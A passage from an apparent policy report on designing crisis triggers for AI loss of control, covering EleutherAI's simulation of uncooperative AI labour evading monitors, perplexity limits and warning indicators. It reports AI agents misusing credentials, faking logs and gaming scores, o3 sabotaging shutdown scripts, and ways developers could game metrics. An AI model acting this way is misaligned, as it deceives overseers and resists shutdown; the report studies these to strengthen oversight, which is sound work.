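The examples so far each cover one system at one moment. EleutherAI's simulation follows how misbehaviour might spread as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. It divides this work into cooperative labour, which helps people oversee AI, and uncooperative labour, which makes AI harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to produce successors that do more of the same. The simulation classifies labour by task rather than by system, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes mostly cooperative labour.

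Four quantities largely determine which pool grows:

- **Leakage:** the share of cooperative labour that accidentally produces uncooperative successors. The central estimate is about 6%.
- **Self-propagation:** how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour. The central estimate is that they are equal.
- **Monitoring against evasion:** how much misbehaviour developers can see. They start out seeing half of it, but a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at producing new ways to hide as a unit of cooperative labour is at producing new ways to look.
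- **Fixing:** how fast developers correct the problems they have seen. Known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months, while AI labour doubles about every five.

At the start, the uncooperative pool makes up 5% of AI labour. A calculation with the central estimates shows why it grows. Suppose the share has reached 10%, human labour has become negligible, and developers intercept 28% of uncooperative labour, as they do at the start. For every 100 units of AI labour:

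1. The 90 cooperative units leak about 5.6 units into the uncooperative pool.
2. The 10 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, which brings the pool to 15.6.
3. Developers intercept 28% of these, and 11.2 remain.
4. Interception also destroys some labour, so the total shrinks to about 97 units, and the uncooperative share is 11.6%.

The share is therefore still rising at 10%. In the full simulation, it levels off near 25%, well above the 10% line that EleutherAI uses to mark a high-risk future. That line is somewhat arbitrary, but it is practical because the model becomes less informative when the uncooperative pool is large. For example, the model leaves out the possibility that uncooperative systems start openly attacking cooperative ones.

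Moving the cut-off greatly changes when a government would respond on the central path. That path reaches "parity", the point at which AI contributes as much as people do to building AI, after about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after parity, crosses 20% more than five years after it, and never reaches 30%. On this path, a government that chose 20% instead of 10% would wait at least three and a half years longer, and one that chose 30% would never respond.

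Moving the line has less effect on how many futures count as bad. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, the uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of runs. About 12% of the rest ended between 10% and 20%, so raising the line from 10% to 20% would increase the share of good futures only from 35% to about 43%. Most bad futures go far beyond either line, and a quarter of the runs that ended above 20% crossed that level within about five months of parity.

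Several single changes would keep the central path below 10%:

| What changes | By how much | Could policy bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI leaks less | From about 6% to below 3% | Mostly a question of how the world turns out |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces less well | At least 30% less effectively than cooperative AI | Mostly a question of how the world turns out |
| Monitoring improves relative to evasion | About three times better | Yes, with about three times the investment |
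| Developers fix known problems faster | About six times faster | Yes |

This advice also depends on where the line is. Even extremely fast fixing leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not seen. Faster fixing alone could therefore bring the share below a 10% line, but getting below a 7% line would also require better monitoring.

Several of the model's inputs are little more than informed guesses, so its 35% share of good futures is better read as a result of its assumptions than as a forecast. Its largest simplification is to treat all of today's misbehaviour as able to pass itself on to later systems, although most of it currently cannot. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread in this way, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5% instead of 25%. That would matter more than moving the line from 10% to 20%, because it would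 take the central path from above both lines to below both. The model also holds its rates steady, which makes the results too optimistic. When leakage and self-propagation were allowed to fluctuate over time, the share of good futures fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a brief bad period can do lasting damage while a brief good one brings little lasting benefit. That is a drop of 6 to 15 percentage points, compared with a gain of about eight from moving the line.

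### How well does observed misbehaviour sort good futures from bad?

Developers see only the part of the true uncooperative share that their monitors catch, which is about 2.5% of tasks at the start of the simulation. EleutherAI tested a simple rule that compares the rate observed later with this starting rate.

| When developers check | Chance of a good future if the observed rate is no higher than at the start | Chance if it is higher |
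|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 35% | 35% |
| At parity between AI and human labour | 60% | 29% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

The rule works to some extent because uncooperative systems have to operate for a while before they can develop new ways to evade monitors, and more of their misbehaviour shows up during that time. Waiting makes the signal clearer, but many of the bad futures are already well advanced by the second check.

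The figures in the table also imply rates of false alarms and misses. For the chance of a good outcome to average 35%, only about a fifth of all futures can have a clean reading at parity. An alarm set at the starting level would therefore go off in roughly 88% of the bad futures and about two thirds of the good ones. At the later check, it would go off in about 93% of the bad futures and half of the good ones. This alarm has a much higher false-alarm rate than the one in the invented example, which flagged 5% of safe systems. Its warnings are right more often only because the base rate is much higher, since 65% of the simulated futures end badly.

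A low observed rate of misbehaviour can never establish that things are going well. For every good path in the simulation, there is a bad path whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of misbehaviour that developers can see, which the modellers put at between 30% and 90% today. A true rate of 10% would therefore produce an observed rate anywhere from 3% to 9%. A government that wanted to act at a true rate of 10% would have to set its cut-off somewhere in that range, and a cautious one would choose 3%, which is barely above the starting rate.

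Observed misbehaviour can justify raising an alarm, but a low observed rate is only a weak reason to cancel one. If monitors correctly identify misbehaviour in 20% of tasks, the true rate must be at least 20%. By parity, about a third of the simulated futures have observed rates more than a percentage point away from those of every good path.

### Is there a natural place for the line?

A natural cut-off marks a point where something in the world changes abruptly, as water does at its freezing point. A conventional cut-off, such as a speed limit, is one people choose because they need a line somewhere. If loss of control had a natural threshold, much of the argument about where to draw the line would become a question of measurement.

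*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models such a threshold using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when a condition changes gradually. In this model, the state of an AI system is like a ball resting in a valley. As a control parameter rises, the valley becomes shallower until, at a critical value, it disappears. The ball then rolls a long way to a new resting place, which represents a catastrophe. Losses are zero below the critical value and can be very large above it.

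The control parameter also fluctuates at random, so it may cross the critical value by accident. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is then almost the same as the probability of crossing:

P(*Y* > *y*) = P(*α* ≥ *α*<sub>c</sub> + *η*(*y*))

Here *Y* is the loss, *y* is some large amount, *α* is the control parameter, *α*<sub>c</sub> is its critical value, and *η*(*y*) is a margin that shrinks to zero as *y* grows. If this is right, people who want to prevent catastrophes can concentrate on keeping *α* away from *α*<sub>c</sub> instead of estimating losses.

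The result depends on the strong assumption that losses are already enormous just past the critical value. In the paper's own worked example, however, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. If losses are proportional to the jump, a loss ten times as large requires going 100 times as far past that value, so the margin grows with the size of the loss instead of shrinking. The chance of a very large loss could then be much smaller than the chance of crossing the critical value. The argument gives no reason to think its assumption is true.

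Perrier also leaves open what the control parameter would be for a real AI system. Candidates include the computing power used in training, how independently the system acts, and the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Nobody can use the parameter to set policy until someone identifies it and finds its critical value.

The critical value is a natural fact, but how far below it to put the policy line depends on how much risk people accept and how precisely they know the value. Suppose the critical value is known to be 100 and the parameter fluctuates around the level a developer sets, with a standard deviation of 5. To keep the chance of crossing the critical value at any given time below 1%, the developer must set the level below about 88. To keep the chance below one in a million, the level must be below about 76. If the critical value is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of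 10, the limit for a 1% chance falls to about 74.

In EleutherAI's simulation, failure is usually gradual. Nothing special happens at parity, and people don't hand over control at any single moment. The modellers conclude that developers should aim to keep control throughout, rather than to reach a particular milestone in good shape. Failure is gradual partly because the modellers hold the model's rates constant. A sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. Observed misbehaviour would probably rise sharply at first, before the new uncooperative systems learned how to hide.

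The simulation has something like a critical point, but it lies in the rates that drive the uncooperative share, not in the share itself. If developers fix known problems too slowly relative to the growth of AI labour, uncooperative labour takes over completely instead of levelling off near a 25% share. In the central estimate, AI labour takes about 1.27 times as long to double as known misbehaviour takes to halve. If AI labour doubled every three months and developers still needed four months to halve known misbehaviour, that ratio would fall to 0.75 and uncooperative labour would take over in the simulation.

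This ratio is arguably a better basis for a natural cut-off than the rate of misbehaviour, because it shows whether developers are keeping up. However, the modellers' estimates from five of Anthropic's model reports range from about 1.1 to 2.0. They are based on scores from a test that Anthropic runs itself, and they cover only the misbehaviour the test can detect. It would be hard to tell how close the real ratio was to the tipping point.

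The cut-off could also be placed in a gap between scores, such as the one between 8.0% and 50.9% in Gray Swan's results. This avoids close calls for now, but the gap depends on which models companies happen to have released. On CheatBench, the second most honest model scored 39%, which would fall inside that gap. The break-even probability is a better justified cut-off because it follows from what is at stake, but it differs for each response, so it doesn't give a single point at which a crisis begins.

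That leaves conventional cut-offs, which can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 km/h prevents accidents although nothing special happens at 51. One way to defend a conventional cut-off is to show that nearby ones would lead to much the same decisions. This is true of any cut-off between 10% and 50% for the five models in Gray Swan's results. It is not true of the 10% cut-off for uncooperative labour, where a small move greatly changes when action is required. On the central path, a 5% cut-off would require action at the start of the simulation, a 10% cut-off after about two and a half years, and a 20% cut-off after more than six.

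## How should a trigger be designed when the risk is poorly measured?

A trigger for a crisis response has to work even though the risk score may be wrong by a factor of ten or more and the people who produce the score may not want to set off the trigger. Triggers based on observable events need the least estimation but may go off too late. If developers are instead required to prove safety in advance, the trigger goes off earlier, but the evidence they need may not exist.

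### What happens once a score has consequences

If a developer must act when its risk score is high, it has an incentive to produce a low score. *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (Infobae, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. At that rate, withdrawing all its models for a month would cost OpenAI about $4 billion in sales. A safety team under such pressure might keep the score below the threshold just by reporting the median risk instead of the mean.

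People also learn to improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. And a company can move the threshold as its models approach it, as critics say Anthropic did when it rewrote its commitments in February 2026.

Some changes to a threshold are justified, because a measure can go out of date without anyone gaming it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, because better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed. A compute threshold at that level therefore misses some very capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* adds that Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. The lower limit would make the rule stricter, including for Anthropic. A policy could let changes that tighten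 a threshold take effect at once, but delay changes that loosen it and not apply them to models that developers have already tested.

Finally, staff may start to ignore an alarm that is usually false, and a sensitive alarm for a rare danger usually is.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Testers calculate the measure in three steps:

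1. The model reads a text that was not in its training data and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
2. Testers take the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate −log *p*.
3. They average this over the whole text. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the "loss".

A lower loss means better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 using natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

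OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68–0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

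Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made perplexity the main measure in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, and point out that OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position.

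Perplexity has tracked progress since GPT-2, while ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models can solve them. But it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

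Kaplan compared several OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and a safety limit needs an upper bound. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

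A limit on loss could even make misalignment worse, because developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's latest models, the automated misalignment score fell as pretraining grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan warns that this trend is harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognising tests.

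Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler version might be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the test tokens. Each of those tokens then adds 13.8 to the sum instead of about 0.7, and the reported loss rises to about 0.83, which would make the model appear a generation older than it is.

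Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using. If someone stole these discoveries or a company broke the agreement, AI could advance suddenly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would provide more time and could be improved later, but they want a competent third party to judge compliance.

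Kaplan's evidence is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against OpenAI's proposal, which combines perplexity with other measurements. A bigger problem is that the proposal is incomplete. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's version has no number or deadline either. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that a limit on AI that designs its own successors may be necessary, but he has not said where to put it.

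Even a complete version would not detect a crisis, because perplexity doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do or how well its safeguards work. One of Kaplan's alternatives is to test directly whether models can evade monitoring, which is much closer to misalignment risk. He would combine this test with capability scores taken after all training, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

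### Capability thresholds with a safety margin

One way to allow for poor measurement is to act well before a model reaches the dangerous level. The margin should depend on how wrong the test could be. For example, METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

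The upper end of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate. If the dangerous level were 40 hours, a developer allowing for an error this large would have to act once a model's estimate passed about 7 hours. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could be used to find the limit of its abilities.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems. If the safety margins for measurement uncertainty keep growing instead, the threshold will eventually flag every new model and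 no longer help anyone choose between them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, shows how much the margin can matter. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks this means Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Because the interval extends below a doubling, Anthropic would have to act under a rule that applied whenever it could not rule out a doubling, but not under one that required confidence that the pace had doubled.

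### Graded responses

A policy with several steps limits the damage from a bad estimate. Suppose it requires extra monitoring at a yearly risk of 0.01%, limits on internal use at 0.1% and a shutdown at 1%. If the estimate is ten times too high, the developer responds one step too strongly. With a single threshold at 1%, the same error could cause a shutdown when the policy should have required nothing.

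Some precautions impose so little burden that developers can apply them to every new model without estimating its risk. Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts safety research from the 14-day wait and decides for itself what counts as safety research.

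The main weakness of graded responses is delay. Each mild step gives people a reason to wait and see whether it worked, and a dangerous system may cause harm before they find out. The policy should therefore let officials skip steps.

### Warning signs borrowed from intelligence work

The Institute for Security and Technology based its warning levels on "indications and warning", a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War. Analysts could not directly observe an enemy's intentions, so they listed what the enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and watched for those actions. An "indicator" is an action on the list, and an "indication" is evidence that it is happening.

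Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for loss of control:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help without approval
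- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less aligned over time

This method requires a steady supply of reports and someone to interpret them, but no probability estimate. However, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find that all seven indicators have already appeared, so analysts can learn little from a single new case. They would have to watch for changes in how often the indicators appear and how serious the cases are. The list also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

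The warning levels can also be hard to apply. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. During the Hugging Face incident, agents used another company's credentials, faked activity logs and pursued a test score in a way nobody intended. Those are arguably three indicators in one case, with concealment and real harm, which suggests Level 4. But OpenAI was able to stop the agents, which suggests Level 3 at most, and they were taking part in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. A government tying emergency powers to these levels would have to decide which criterion takes priority.

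### Incidents and failed shutdowns

A trigger can instead be a specific event, such as a model getting internet access it should not have, so that people don't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe before responding. According to Infobae, an internal OpenAI model went online during training on 20 September 2026 because of a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later.

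A failed attempt to stop a system is an especially relevant event because it is close to loss of control itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in every model. A policy would have to exclude deliberate experiments like these, or researchers would set off a crisis response whenever they studied the problem. Developers could also regularly practise stopping their working agents and treat any unexplained failure as a trigger.

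Event-based triggers work only if smaller incidents come before the catastrophe and someone notices them, so they offer little protection against a model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. They are therefore useful as a minimum, but they do not replace limits on what untested models can access.

### Making the developer prove safety

A government could also reverse the burden of proof, so that a model stays restricted until its developer shows that the risk is below the threshold. Altman and Brockman's proposal takes this approach by requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Because uncertainty would keep a model restricted, its developer would have a reason to measure the risk better.

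Tests alone may never provide enough evidence of safety, because some dangerous models may pass them all. A strict regulator would then approve nothing, and a lenient one might accept any well-written argument. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a convincing safety case is easier to game than a perplexity limit, which is at least a concrete number.

This design suits new models better than ones already in wide use, whose withdrawal could disrupt essential services.

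### Separate lines for entering and leaving a crisis

If the same threshold starts and ends a crisis response, random errors in the risk estimate can switch the response on and off. Suppose the true risk stays at 1%, and monthly estimates typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. With a single threshold at 1%, each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it, so the response would switch on or off about every two months. If the response starts above 1% but ends only below 0.3%, random error would produce an estimate low enough to end it in about 4% of months, or about once every two years.

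The thresholds for starting and ending a crisis response can also use different measures. In Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop because of a model's perplexity and resume because monitoring had improved. This avoids ending the response merely because the shutdown has lowered the current risk.

The disadvantage is that false alarms last longer, which could make people reluctant to declare a crisis at all. A fixed date for an outside review would limit this problem.

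The Hugging Face incident allows a rough comparison of the designs. The last column benefits from hindsight.

| Design | What someone has to measure | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold with a margin | What the model can do, and how wrong the test could be | Stronger isolation before the tests, if the margin was wide enough |
| Graded responses | The approximate level of risk | A short pause after the alert of 27 June |
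| Indications and warning | How often listed behaviours occur | A wider investigation in late May, when a team noticed the message board |
| Incident trigger | Whether a defined event has happened | A halt in late May, when the same team noticed forbidden internet access |
| Reversed burden of proof | Whether the evidence of safety is sufficient | No tests until OpenAI had shown that the sandboxes were secure |
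| Separate lines | The risk that would remain after restarting | No restart after the July outage, and so no renewed internet access on 8 July |

### Who decides?

The developer can act fastest and knows most about its models, but it also loses most from a shutdown. Outsiders may be unable to check even an announced pause. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can verify the new one. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic also mentioned one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume.

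Outside assessors who work inside the company can reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that six METR staff had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

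Redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted evidence.

For a crisis trigger, assessors' right to publish their conclusions matters more than their right to publish the evidence. A delay that does little harm to a routine review could make a warning useless, so assessors would need a way to alert a regulator immediately and without redactions. They would also need the authority to make the developer respond, which a right to publish does not give them.

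Only a government can compel every developer to act. Companies that coordinate on their own also face legal risks. Infobae reports that four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September, arguing that an agreement to slow down would limit improvements to the products they pay for. But governments usually act more slowly and know less about the models. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research wants to narrow this gap by having companies report how much of their AI development is automated.

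These strengths suggest a division of labour. The developer would have to pause as soon as a defined event occurred, without waiting for permission. Outside assessors would have to agree before it resumed. A government would set the thresholds in advance, hear appeals and handle anything that affected more than one company.

### What has to be ready first

A trigger is useful only if people know what to do when it goes off. Somani and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. Their recommendations cover what should be in place beforehand:

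- **Detection:** a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for recognising it, and better information about who has large amounts of computing power.
- **Escalation:** written procedures and regular exercises at AI companies, channels for reporting incidents to governments, and protection for employees who raise concerns.
- **Containment:** measures that people can apply quickly and adapt to the situation, and more research into which of them work.

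Exercises are especially important because they can expose problems that are hard to see in a written plan. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two simulated crises involving loss of control and found a large gap in participants' understanding of its consequences. A developer could also use exercises to time how long it takes to reach the right people, stop every copy of a model and confirm that none is still running, and then set the trigger early enough to leave time for those steps.

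If society limits AI systems' access in advance, enough to stay out of what Stix and colleagues at Apollo call the state of vulnerability, people will have more time to respond, whatever the true probability of misalignment. Hospitals, power companies and other essential users would also need a way to keep working without the model, or officials might reasonably refuse to shut it down.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Models that anyone can download are a further problem because users can modify and run them with little oversight. Developers cannot shut down every copy of these models, so the last reliable time to apply a threshold is before release.
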